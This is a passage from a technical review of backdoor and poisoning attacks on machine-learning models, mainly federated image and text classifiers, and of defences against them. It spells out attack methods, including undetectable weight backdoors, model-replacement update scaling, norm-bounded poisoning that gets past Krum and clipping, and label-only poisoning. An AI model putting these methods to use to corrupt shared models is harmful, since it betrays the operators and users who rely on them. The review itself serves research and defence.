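Suppose a training method always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the backdoored classifier will have an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can reliably distinguish it from a robust one, because such a test would detect the backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. This argument starts from a training method that, without tampering, would produce a model with no adversarial examples, whereas the theorem by Wang and colleagues starts from a model's adversarial examples.

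A test can avoid approving bad models only by also rejecting nearly all the good ones from the same training method. For tests that can only query the model, the signature backdoor creates this problem with any training method. For tests that read the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only the two methods with random first layers. Certifying the training process, including its random numbers, avoids the problem because the defender can then check more than the finished model.

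### Undetectable backdoors in deeper networks

Two papers from 2026 extend the results to deeper networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a pretrained image classifier, as a supplier on a public website might. They make a small, sparse change to the weights of its final layers and add random noise to hide it. They prove that distinguishing this model from a clean one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

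On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than guessing. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, they averaged 0.12 over nine combinations of network and dataset.

The proof depends on comparing the backdoored model with a noisy clean model, because a trained network has only one set of weights and no natural distribution to compare it with. A defender who had the original weights could look for changes. The proof assumes that the noisy clean model gives the same answers as the original, but clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A fall of several points could reveal the backdoor to anyone who knew the original accuracy, though someone who downloads a model may not know it.

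Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor is undetectable even to defenders with unlimited computing power. Their networks begin with a fixed random layer that reduces *n* input numbers to a much smaller number, *m*, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker knows a vector *z* of whole numbers that the first layer maps to nearly zero, so adding *z* to any input barely changes the output. For example, if a unit in the first layer has weights 0.62, −1.31 and 0.70, adding *z* = (1, 1, 1) to its inputs changes its value by only 0.01.

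Honest networks of this kind also contain such vectors. The attacker already knows one, but anyone else would have to find one from the weights, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The tampering therefore leaves almost nothing to detect. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no test can distinguish tampered networks from honest ones with an advantage of more than about √(*m*/*n*), which is 0.1 for a network with *n* = 10,000 inputs and *m* = 100 units.

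Unlike the others in the literature, this backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output. This could hide a change that should affect the output, but it does not let the attacker choose an arbitrary label. Both 2026 attacks require the attacker to alter the input, and neither paper proves that a backdoor triggered by rare natural inputs is undetectable.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

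A company that holds its own training data could look for poisoned examples instead of inspecting the model. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that finding them is impossible without some assumption about the data or the attack. They give examples rather than a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained classifier then tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible and correctly labelled photograph, so there is no obvious reason to filter it out.

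Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on unseen examples with a certain feature after training on *k* examples that have it, where a higher output means more support for the label in the data. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength as the effect on the model of adding one more training example with that feature. They assume that the backdoor is stronger than every other feature shared by the same number of training images. They prove that a search for the strongest feature then finds exactly the poisoned images, provided that a linear formula can predict accurately enough how each training image affects the model. The exact search takes too long, so in practice they use an approximation.

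The researchers tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. Without a defence, the models correctly classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of images with the trigger. After the researchers removed the most suspicious images and retrained, this rose to between 83.1% and 85.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, which looks for examples that do not help the model with the rest of the data, did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71.3% on another.

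The assumption initially failed in one experiment, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Training on half of the poisoned images taught the model the backdoor so thoroughly that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to 0. The method worked after the researchers trained each model on 30% of the data instead of 50%. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of *k*, but a defender has to measure its strength near that value.

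### Is an edge-case backdoor the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues did not test natural rare inputs, but going by their definition, the Southwest plane backdoor could well meet their assumption. A model that has never seen these planes would mostly classify them as planes, so *g*(0) for the label "truck" is low. After training on 784 mislabelled photographs, it would classify most of them as trucks, so the output rises a lot over those 784 images. They would make up about 1.5% of the training data, the same share as in three of the eight attacks.

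Correctly labelled groups of rare images can be strong features too. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on the breed. Suppose a training set contains 50 photographs of a breed that looks like a fox, all correctly labelled "dog", and 50 Southwest planes labelled "truck". The model would have to learn both groups as exceptions to what it would otherwise predict, and the breed might be the stronger feature. The method would then remove the dog photographs first. The smaller the backdoor, the more likely that some correctly labelled group of the same size is at least as strong.

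A random-label attack probably does not satisfy the assumption at all. Its target images share no feature, so training on some of them does not help the model assign the attacker's labels to the rest.

Edge-case images, unlike images of cats in hats, have false labels. This helps the defender, because a person who looked at the photographs would see planes labelled as trucks. A federated server could not use the method of Khaddaj and colleagues, because it cannot retrain on chosen subsets of the clients' images.

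### When a defender can win

A defender does not always need to find the backdoor. In 2024 Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied a game in which the attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a true function from a known family, then alters the function on a small share of those inputs. The defender sees the altered model and one input drawn at random from the distribution, and must decide whether the model's answer on that input matches the true function.

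The outcome depends on how varied the family is. Suppose it contains every possible labelling of 1,000 inputs, and the attacker picks a labelling at random and flips the label of the input the defender will be asked about. The flipped labelling is as plausible as the original, so the defender can only guess. If the family instead contains only rules of the form "yes above some cut-off", a single flipped label stands out from its neighbours and the defender can correct it. For defenders with unlimited computing time, the VC dimension essentially determines which families they can protect, much as it determines which families can be learned from examples.

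With limited computing time, a defender can protect every family that is efficiently learnable. The altered model is right on almost all inputs, so the defender can use it to label random examples, train a fresh model on them and compare the two models. Some, but not all, families that are not efficiently learnable can also be protected efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly distributed inputs, defending is faster than learning.

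The game does not fit edge-case backdoors well, because the defender must judge a randomly chosen input. If Southwest planes make up one photograph in 100,000, a defender could fail on all of them and still win almost every game. Retraining on ordinary photographs might well remove the backdoor in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this for an input that the attacker chooses because it is rare.

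### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the input but assume that nature determines the true labels and the distribution of inputs. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs without detecting them.

The method works when the true labels follow a rule that connects different inputs. Suppose the correct output is 3*x*, and a model gives it everywhere except at *x* = 10, where a backdoor makes it output 0. The defender can query the model at 4 and 16 and average the outputs, 12 and 48. This gives 30, the correct output for 10, without querying the model at 10. The full method uses many random pairs, chosen so that each query on its own looks like an ordinary input. A backdoor that affects few ordinary inputs will then rarely affect a query.

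Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For yes-or-no labels, their method rebuilds the whole model and works for rules including shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. The defender needs only to query the model, so the method works even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. They also prove that some assumption about the data is necessary.

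A related defence, randomised smoothing, adds noise to an input several times and combines the model's answers. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. The 2024 paper explains that the defence fails in general because an attacker can corrupt the answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. An edge-case backdoor may do this without extra effort, since a photograph of a Southwest plane still shows the plane after slight noise is added.

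Querying distant inputs avoids that problem but requires a known rule that connects them to the target. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs follow a linear or low-degree polynomial rule in their pixels. The method also guarantees only that the answer hardly depends on whether the model had a backdoor and that answers are accurate on average, not that the answer for a particular rare input is correct. If the rare inputs are genuine exceptions to the rule, the method can remove the attacker's influence and still give the wrong label.

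## Experiments with random labels and whole-class backdoors

Honest clients should find it easiest to undo an attack on common inputs, because their data contain many similar examples with correct labels. Four research groups tested such attacks in simulated federated learning between 2018 and 2021. Clipping stopped a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy in a 2019 test but failed completely in a 2021 test.

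| Experiment | Clients | Malicious clients | Target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018 | 10, all in every round | 1 | One picture of a sandal |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018, images | 100, with 10 per round | 1 or more | Cars that share a feature |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018, text | 83,293, with 100 per round | 1 or more | The last word of certain sentences |
| Sun and colleagues, 2019 | 3,383, with 30 per round | 3.3% or 0.33% | About 300 7s by 30 writers |
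| Panda and colleagues, 2021, random labels | 10,000 or 100,000, with 100 per round | 2% | 500 random images |
| Panda and colleagues, 2021, whole class | 35,000, with 35 per round | 1,000 | About 3,000 7s |

### One chosen picture

The scaled-up update of Bhagoji and colleagues succeeded against plain averaging, but data poisoning did not, even when the malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal picture to its own roughly 6,000 images.

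They then tried two rules for combining updates that are meant to withstand malicious clients. Krum adopts one client's update unchanged, so the attacker no longer has to outweigh nine others. The attacker scaled the malicious part of its update by two instead of ten, and kept the whole update close to the average of the honest updates from the previous round. Krum selected this update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model learned the false label while still classifying other clothing well. Against the second rule, the coordinate median, the attacker did not scale its update. The model gave the false label with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

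These results do not contradict the proofs for the two rules. The proofs concern whether training converges to a good model, and a model can misclassify one sandal and still be very good on average. The proofs also assume conditions that neural networks generally do not meet. However, the attack targeted only one picture, and the attacker trained on the same picture that the researchers used to measure success. The experiment therefore shows that a client can force the model to memorise an exception, but not that it can teach the model a general rule.

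### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted a rule that would work on new inputs, such as "cars with racing stripes are birds". Their attack follows directly from the averaging formula. Let *G* be the shared model, *Lᵢ* the model that client *i* returns, *n* the total number of clients and η the server's learning rate. The new shared model is

G′ = G + (η/n) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

The attacker has trained a backdoored model *X* and wants *G′* to equal *X*. Solving for the model that it must submit gives

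L(attacker) = G + (n/η)(X − G) − Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over the honest clients

The attacker does not know the last term, but it is close to zero late in training, so the attacker can ignore it and multiply *X* − *G* by *n*/η. This factor was about 100 in the image and text experiments. Early in training the last term is large, and backdoors planted then soon disappeared. In a text model trained for 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted after the first 1,000 tended to last.

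The text model predicted the next word in Reddit posts. In one backdoor, the attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, reached an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of the clients, or about 2,080, for a similar result, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 400. A single attacker could also plant ten such sentences in one round. Each then worked at least 90% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

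In the same experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made some early measurements of how much rarity helps an attacker. They changed one word of the pasta sentence at a time and recorded the norm of the update required for the backdoor.

| Last two words | Change | Norm of update |
|---|---|---|
| is delicious | None | 53.3 |
| is palatable | Rarer word to predict | 89.5 |
| is amazing | More common word to predict | 37.3 |
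| looks delicious | Rarer trigger word | 45.7 |
| tastes delicious | Much rarer trigger word | 26.7 |

A rarer trigger needed a smaller update, which is easier to hide from a server that measures norms. This comparison is cleaner than the one between green cars and striped walls because only one word changes, though "tastes" makes "delicious" a likely next word even without an attack. Rare triggers may also last longer in this kind of model. About 94% of its weights describe individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data, so fewer honest clients disturb a backdoor whose trigger words are rare.

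Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with 1,000 clients per round, 5% of them malicious, and a bound of 15. The results were mixed. Five of the ten sentences needed updates larger than this bound, but some of the others still worked very well. Bounds low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. A median-based rule also reduced it, from 19.3% to 16.2%, even when there was no attack.

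### Clipping succeeds, then fails

Sun and colleagues were more optimistic about clipping. Without a defence, their attack on handwritten 7s from chosen writers worked much better with a malicious client in every round than with one in every tenth round. The attack became weak when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, and it also weakened as the number of chosen writers rose from 10 to 50.

Clipping with a bound of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. Clipping with a bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise then helped. Sun and colleagues found these bounds by testing them against their own attack, and offered no method for choosing one in advance.

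Panda and colleagues tested clipping again two years later, along with their own defence, SparseFed, which combines clipping with a limit on how many weights can change in each round. For the random-label attack, they drew 500 images from the test set. An average of two malicious devices took part in each round throughout training, and they sent identical updates. Each honest device held images from only one class.

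The number of devices in this experiment is uncertain. The main text gives 100,000, but the appendix describes 10,000 devices with five images each, which accounts for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The difference probably matters little for the attack, since both versions have 100 devices per round, 2% of them malicious on average. But it affects the claim that the simulation resembles a real system, because with 10,000 devices each one takes part about 24 times.

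For the whole-class attack, Panda and colleagues used handwritten characters and tried to make the model classify every 7 as a 1. Each device took part only once in this experiment. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with clipping added to every defence. The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, which was 90.0% with no defence.

| Defence | Random labels, CIFAR-10 | Random labels, CIFAR-100 | Random labels, Fashion-MNIST | 7s read as 1s | Accuracy without attack |
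|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone, bound 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | Training failed | 80.8% |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | Training failed | 80.4% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% | 79.8% |

Krum and the coordinate median are missing because models trained with them never learned CIFAR-10 and stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing.

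SparseFed's 4.6% is close to chance. A model with 80% accuracy mislabels 20% of images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would output the attacker's label about 2% of the time. The defence therefore removed nearly all of the attack in this test.

An appendix table in the same paper is less favourable to SparseFed. On CIFAR-10, with 200 malicious devices among 10,000, the attack success rate was 25.6% with SparseFed, 92.6% with Bulyan and 100% with the trimmed mean. SparseFed still did much better than the other two, but the model learned about 128 of the 500 false labels instead of 23, so the order of the defences is more reliable than the exact rates. For the whole-class attack, the appendix gives a success rate of 1.95% instead of 2.86%, and 6.72% for a similar attack on 4s and 9s.

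SparseFed also lowers test accuracy by more than the paper's summary suggests. Panda and colleagues write that the loss is no more than 1%, but their table shows a loss of 10.2 points on CIFAR-10 when the server changes 1,000 weights per round, the setting that the main text gives for this dataset. With 50,000 weights per round, the loss was 3 points.

### Why the results on clipping differ

The simplest difference is the norm bound. Panda and colleagues used 5, a bound at which clipping had already failed for Sun and colleagues, and rejected 3 because it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five points. However, the same norm can mean different things in different networks, so the bounds are only partly comparable.

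The number of attackers explains little of the difference in results. The successful defence in 2019 faced one malicious client among 30 in every round, while the failures in 2021 involved a slightly smaller share, on average two among 100 or one among 35.

Collusion matters more for some defences than for others. When two attackers were in the same round, Sun and colleagues had them split one update, while Panda and colleagues had each send the whole update. Clipping limits each client separately, so two identical updates move the model twice as far as one. Even so, clipping allowed attackers to move the model about the same distance per round in both experiments. In Panda and colleagues' experiment, two attackers among 100 clients with a bound of 5 could move it by 2 × 5/100 = 0.1. In Sun and colleagues', one attacker among 30 with a bound of 3 could move it by 3/30 = 0.1.

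Identical updates also help the attackers against Bulyan, because they look like close neighbours. In a test with half as many malicious devices and no collusion, Bulyan with clipping held the random-label attack to 10%.

Improving the attack seems to have made more difference. The basic attack of Panda and colleagues succeeded on only 13.6% of the 500 images, with an average of one malicious device per round and a bound of 5. They then changed how the attacker trained its update, for example by training on a few target images at a time. The same number of devices could then plant nearly all 500 labels, or about half of them if ordinary accuracy could fall by no more than five points.

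The attack also lasted throughout training, which took 2,400 rounds on CIFAR-10. The server used momentum, so it carried 90% of each round's movement into the next. A push repeated every round then grows to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size. Honest clients also benefit from momentum, but less late in training, when their updates shrink. When Panda and colleagues removed momentum, the attack's success against clipping fell to 4.6%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, to 53%, so the model was learning poorly in general.

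The 2019 result therefore shows that clipping can stop a particular attack when the bound is chosen with that attack in mind. It gives little assurance against an attacker who knows the bound and trains a malicious update to stay within it. Panda and colleagues tested SparseFed against an attacker who knew which weights the server was about to change, and the knowledge hardly helped. But SparseFed failed completely without clipping.

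### What a routine test would show

Forcing the model to memorise random labels for 500 target images evidently damaged its answers on other images too. On a system without defences, the attack lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 78.0%, whereas errors on the target images alone could have lowered it by at most five points, spread evenly over the ten classes. In another test, which used clipping, Panda and colleagues excluded the 500 images and still found a loss of 7.1 points.

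An operator who knew what accuracy to expect would notice such a loss, but might attribute it to a poor training run because it is spread so evenly. Smaller attacks are harder to notice. When ten malicious devices planted 50 false labels in an undefended model, its accuracy was still 88.4%.

In the whole-class attack, the 3,000 or so 7s were less than 4% of the validation images, but overall accuracy fell from 82.0% to about 76%. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is not stealthy. The attack is a hard test for a defence that has to work during training, but a model with this backdoor would probably fail an ordinary check before release.

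Neither attack targets rare inputs, so the figures of 4.6% and 2.86% are weak evidence about edge-case backdoors. The SparseFed appendix contains one experiment that comes closer, in which the attacker teaches a next-word model to complete a sentence about people in Athens with "rude". Panda and colleagues call this an edge-case attack and their main experiments base-case ones. The attacker took part only briefly, and the researchers measured how quickly the backdoor faded afterwards. It took hold slightly faster under SparseFed than under clipping with a bound of 3, then disappeared much faster. They show this as a curve for one sentence and did not test an attacker who keeps coming back.

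### Groups within a class

Groups such as aeroplanes seen from below fall between a list of random images and a whole class. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks on such groups in ordinary training, where one trainer holds all the data. The attacker can only add mislabelled examples, and cannot see the training set or alter inputs at test time. As *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains, the target is a distribution of inputs rather than a known list, so the attack has to work on examples the attacker has never seen.

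Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters according to the values they produced in a network's last layer. They then added roughly as many mislabelled images as a cluster contained and measured the error on new images from that cluster. The training set had 25,000 images.

- In a large pretrained network, about 126 added images raised the error on the worst-affected cluster by 74 percentage points.
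- The average rise over the ten worst-affected clusters was 52 points.
- For the five worst-affected clusters, accuracy on images outside the cluster fell by an average of 1.3 points.
- In a smaller network trained from scratch, the rise for the worst-affected cluster was 35 points.

These figures describe the most vulnerable of 100 clusters, so an attacker who targets a particular group may have much less success. The error rose by only about 16 points when the attacker found its clusters using a different network from the one under attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in a dataset about adults' incomes still differed widely in vulnerability under stronger attacks.

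The method also works on groups of people. In the same kind of income data, Jagielski and colleagues targeted Black women whose education ended with high school. Accuracy for this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many examples as the group contained.

Another experiment compared coherent targets with random ones using the same attack, an existing method called Witches' Brew. Each attack used 500 poisoned images to target 30 images. On average, the model misclassified 7.2% of the targets when they were chosen at random from one class and 13.4% when they came from one cluster within a class. This supports the view that random targets are harder because the model has to learn each one separately. However, the attack did poorly in both cases, and the random targets, which shared a class, were still more alike than images from all ten classes would be.

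### Why small groups are cheap to attack

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot resist these attacks. Suppose the data consist of *k* separate groups and the learner assigns each group the most common label among its own examples. If a group has 50 honest examples labelled "plane", an attacker who adds 51 labelled "truck" changes the answer for the whole group. The smallest group has at most *n*/*k* of the *n* training examples, and they show that an attack of that size is enough to prevent the learner from reliably returning the clean model.

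If the smallest group makes up a share α of the distribution, a second part of the theorem guarantees that fewer than 2α*n* added examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−α*n*/2). For a group with a share of 0.1% in a dataset of 50,000, fewer than 100 examples are enough, and the chance of failure is at most about one in 70 billion.

Unlike the weight-change bound of Wang and colleagues, this result ties the number of poisoned examples an attack needs directly to how common its target is, so a group half as frequent needs half as many. But real networks do not treat groups as wholly separate. Even when the attacker added twice as many examples as a group contained, the model never got every member wrong, presumably because it also learned from similar images outside the group. The theorem also does not account for human help. Someone who collects a carefully labelled test set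 for each group could notice the attack if they think of the right groups.

Automatic filters did poorly in a test on photographs of faces. Activation clustering found all the poisoned images but discarded a quarter of the training data to do so, and the extra error on the target group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral signatures found fewer than half of the poisoned images, and the extra error rose to 29 points.

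### Changing only the labels

In all these attacks the attacker supplies its own examples or updates. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), Jha, Hayase and Oh asked what an attacker can do by changing labels alone, as a dishonest worker paid to label images might. Their method, FLIP, chooses ordinary training images to mislabel so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on images with a trigger would. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with 2% of the labels changed gave the attacker's label to 99.4% of test images with the trigger, and its accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 points.

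In FLIP, the trigger never appears in the training images, so a filter that looks for an unusual pattern in them would find nothing. A person who checked the labels could still find the errors. The false labels look like scattered mistakes, much like those in a random-label attack, but together they teach the model a rule that works on new images.

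## The 2020 experiments with backdoors on rare inputs

If honest clients undo a backdoor by training on correct examples of its target inputs, an attacker should do better with inputs that honest clients lack. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated federated learning on five tasks, three with images and two with text. In the main set-up, only the attacker held examples from the target set.

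### The five tasks

| Data | Model | Clients | Clients per round | Starting accuracy | Target set and false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-9 | 200 | 10 | 77.68% | Southwest Airlines planes, "truck" |
| EMNIST handwritten digits | LeNet | 3,383 | 30 | 88% | 7s from Swedish church records, "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-11 | 1,000 | 10 | 69.02% | People in traditional Cretan costume, one random class |
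| Tweets | LSTM | 1,948 | 10 | 75% | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, "negative" |
| Reddit posts | LSTM | 80,000 | 100 or 10 | 18.86% | Sentences about Athens, an unflattering last word |

VGG and LeNet are image networks, and an LSTM is a network that processes text one word at a time. ImageNet contains about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The tweet model classifies tweets as positive or negative, and the Reddit model predicts the next word. For the Reddit task, Wang and colleagues report 100 clients per round in the main text but 10 in the appendix.

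In the image tasks, each client held a different number of images and a different mixture of classes. The tweets were divided evenly and at random among the clients, while each Reddit client held the posts of one real user.

The target sets were small. For the costumes, Wang and colleagues trained the attack on 67 photographs and tested it on 33, again adding rotated copies. With 33 separate photographs, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. For the tweets, they used 200 to train the attack and another 120 to test it. In the Athens task, the attacker's data contained the chosen sentence 100 times, each after a different piece of ordinary text.

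For the digits, the attacker mixed 66 Swedish 7s with 100 ordinary digits, while the average honest client held about 101 digits. The server gives more weight to clients with more data, so the attacker would contribute about 5% of the average in a typical round of 30 clients, instead of 3% with equal weights.

### What the attacker controls

In the data-poisoning attack, the malicious client trains on a mixture of mislabelled rare inputs and correctly labelled ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues found that the attack was weak when the mixture contained too few rare inputs. Training on rare inputs alone also usually weakened the attack, and it changed the model more, which makes the update easier to reject.

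In the model-poisoning attacks, the client also controls how it trains. It uses projected gradient descent, repeatedly pulling its model back towards the shared one so that the finished update stays within a chosen length. One version of the attack sends this update as it is. The other scales it up before sending, as in model replacement, but starts with an update small enough to stay within the limit after scaling.

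In most experiments, one attacker took part in every tenth round. For CIFAR-10, the server clipped updates to a norm of 2. If the ten clients in a round have equal weight, each attack moves the shared model by at most 0.2. Over 500 rounds, 50 attacks could move it by up to 10 if they all push in the same direction and honest training undoes none of it.

### Results against each defence

Wang and colleagues plot their results over training rounds, averaged over three runs, and state in the text which attacks succeeded. The table combines their results for the planes and the tweets.

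| Defence | Data poisoning | Model poisoning within a norm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| RFA | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Fails for planes, succeeds for tweets | Succeeds |

Data poisoning fails against Krum because training on mislabelled planes changes the model a lot, so the resulting update is far from the others. Clipping and RFA reduce the influence of such an update but do not discard it, so the attacker can plant the backdoor gradually. The poisoned tweets produced a less unusual update. Multi-Krum, which discards only a few updates per round, accepted it, while Krum, which keeps only one, rejected it.

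Krum can make model poisoning stronger because it adopts a single update unchanged. If it selects the attacker's update, the attacker gets the effect of model replacement without having to scale up the update, and the server discards all the honest updates from that round.

A short malicious update can also look more typical to Krum than an honest one. Suppose honest updates scatter independently around their mean with variance *v*, and the attacker's update lies a distance *b* from that mean. The average squared distances are

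between two honest updates: 2v

between the attacker's update and an honest one: v + b²

The attacker is closer to the honest clients than they are to each other when *b*² is less than *v*. With *v* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the squared distance is 2 between two honest clients and 1.25 between the attacker and an honest client.

The attacker did need to adapt to each defence. On CIFAR-10, an update with a norm small enough for clipping was still too large for Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, so Wang and colleagues made it smaller and reduced it further as training went on. In the 2019 experiments on clipping, the researchers had instead chosen the bound to suit the attack. A real attacker might be able to tune its updates in a similar way, because the server sends it the current model whenever it takes part, and it can test whether the backdoor works on that model.

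They also argue that an attacker who controls its update can get past any robust aggregation rule by making its model resemble the honest ones. This claim has a limit, because an update identical to an honest one contains no backdoor. In the experiments, the attacker's updates were close enough to honest ones to get past these rules and still carry these backdoors. A trimmed mean that removed the highest and lowest 10% of values worked better as a defense. The plane backdoor still reached a success rate of 35%, but it took about 1,500 rounds, three times as long.

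The introduction to the paper by Wang and colleagues lists defences based on differential privacy among those that the attacks withstand, but in their own experiment the plane backdoor survived only weak noise. Stronger noise stopped it, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. They tried noise with standard deviations from about 0.0005 to 0.003 per weight. In a network with 9.2 million weights, that noise has a total length of about 1.5 to 9 in each round, compared with at most 2 for a clipped update.

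Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attacks beat every defence, and they leave open whether some defence would stop them. In their online summary of the paper, they write more boldly that "we finally conclude the saga". The more cautious version fits the evidence better, because they tested a handful of aggregation rules and no defence designed for rare inputs.

Every simulation began with a model that already performed its task reasonably well, which also favoured the attacker because backdoors planted late in training tend to last longer. This is realistic, because a company may keep updating a model for years after releasing it. But the results provide little evidence about whether a backdoor planted in the first rounds of training would survive to the end.

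### How often the attacker takes part, and how large the model is

Wang and colleagues varied the frequency of the plane attack in two ways. In one set of runs, a single attacker took part in every round, or in every 10th, 20th or 100th. In the other, between 0.5% and 5% of the clients were malicious and the server picked participants at random. The model learned the backdoor more slowly when attacks were rarer, but Wang and colleagues report that even infrequent attacks gradually succeeded if training went on long enough.

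Each of the 200 clients joins one round in 20 on average, so one malicious client, or 0.5% of the total, attacks about once every 20 rounds, and two attack about once every ten rounds, which matches the usual schedule. For CIFAR-10, the paper's claim that 0.5% to 1% of clients are enough is therefore based on one or two clients. In the ImageNet task, the attacker was one of the ten clients in every fourth round, which is one participant in 40, or 2.5%.

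Picking clients at random from a pool also makes the outcome less predictable than a fixed schedule does. A lone malicious client has a (19/20)^50, or 8%, chance of not being picked in 50 rounds, which gives honest clients more time to undo the effect of its earlier updates. At other times the server might pick it twice in quick succession. Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers act independently, and expected that cooperation would make them stronger.

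Wang and colleagues tested whether spare capacity helps the attacker by halving and doubling the width of the convolutional layers in the CIFAR-10 network. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because it doubles both the inputs and outputs of each layer, so the three networks have about 2.3, 9.2 and 37 million weights. The backdoor was easiest to plant in the widest network and hardest in the thinnest. The tweet model showed the same trend when each word was represented by 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers, and the backdoor was easy to plant at 100 and 200.

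These results agree with the theory that backdoors use capacity the main task leaves free, but they do not rule out other explanations. The smaller models were also less accurate on ordinary data, so they may learn everything less well, including the attacker's examples. A defender who chose a smaller model for safety would also lose accuracy.

### Honest clients that the defences exclude

A rule that rejects unusual updates may also reject updates from honest clients with unusual data. To measure this, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten of the 200 honest clients, then recorded whose updates each rule accepted. Krum never used an update from any of the ten. Random selection would have picked one of them about 25 times in 500 rounds.

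Multi-Krum accepted some of these clients' updates, but less often than those of other clients. It did so mainly when several of these clients took part in the same round, because it discards too few updates to exclude them all. As Wang and colleagues added more noise, accuracy fell further on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's ordinary planes or on the test set as a whole.

Another experiment tested how excluding clients' updates affects the model. In every round, 91 honest clients took part, each with a random share of CIFAR-10. One of them also had 588 photographs of planes from another airline, WOW, all correctly labelled "airplane". An attacker submitted updates trained on mislabelled Southwest planes for 50 rounds in a row. Krum excluded both the attacker's updates and those of the client with the WOW planes. The backdoor's success rate stayed low, but the model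 could not recognise the WOW planes.

To express the harm as a number, Wang and colleagues used the accuracy-parity ratio. If *pᵢ* is the model's accuracy on client *i*'s data, then

accuracy-parity ratio = smallest pᵢ / largest pᵢ

The ratio is 1 when the model is equally accurate for every client, and 0 when it gets everything wrong for at least one of them. With CIFAR-10, each client has a random share of about 549 images, and the unusual client also has 588 images of WOW planes. Suppose the model classifies 80% of ordinary images correctly but none of the WOW planes. Its accuracy for the unusual client is 0.8 × 549 / (549 + 588), or 39%, and the ratio is 39/80, or about 0.48. The average accuracy over all 91 clients would still be 79.5%, so an operator who looked only at the average would hardly notice the problem.

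Without a defence, the ratio was higher because the server used the WOW photographs, but the model also learned the backdoor. Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and fairness.

The WOW experiment is weaker evidence for that trade-off than the count of accepted updates. Krum uses one update per round, so with 92 clients it ignores 91 of them whatever data they hold. A rule that chose at random would have had a 58% chance of never picking the client with the WOW planes in 50 rounds. That client also had about twice as much data as the others, and Wang and colleagues found that clients with more data send larger updates, so Krum may have rejected its updates partly because of their size. Giving another client 588 extra photographs of ordinary planes would have separated the effect of having more data from the effect of the WOW planes.

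The concern extends beyond this experiment. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that many defences rely on honest clients being close together and malicious ones being farther away. This is true only if the honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. In the experiments on Southwest planes, ten honest clients and one attacker all had unusual data, and Krum treated them alike.

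### When honest clients hold the same inputs

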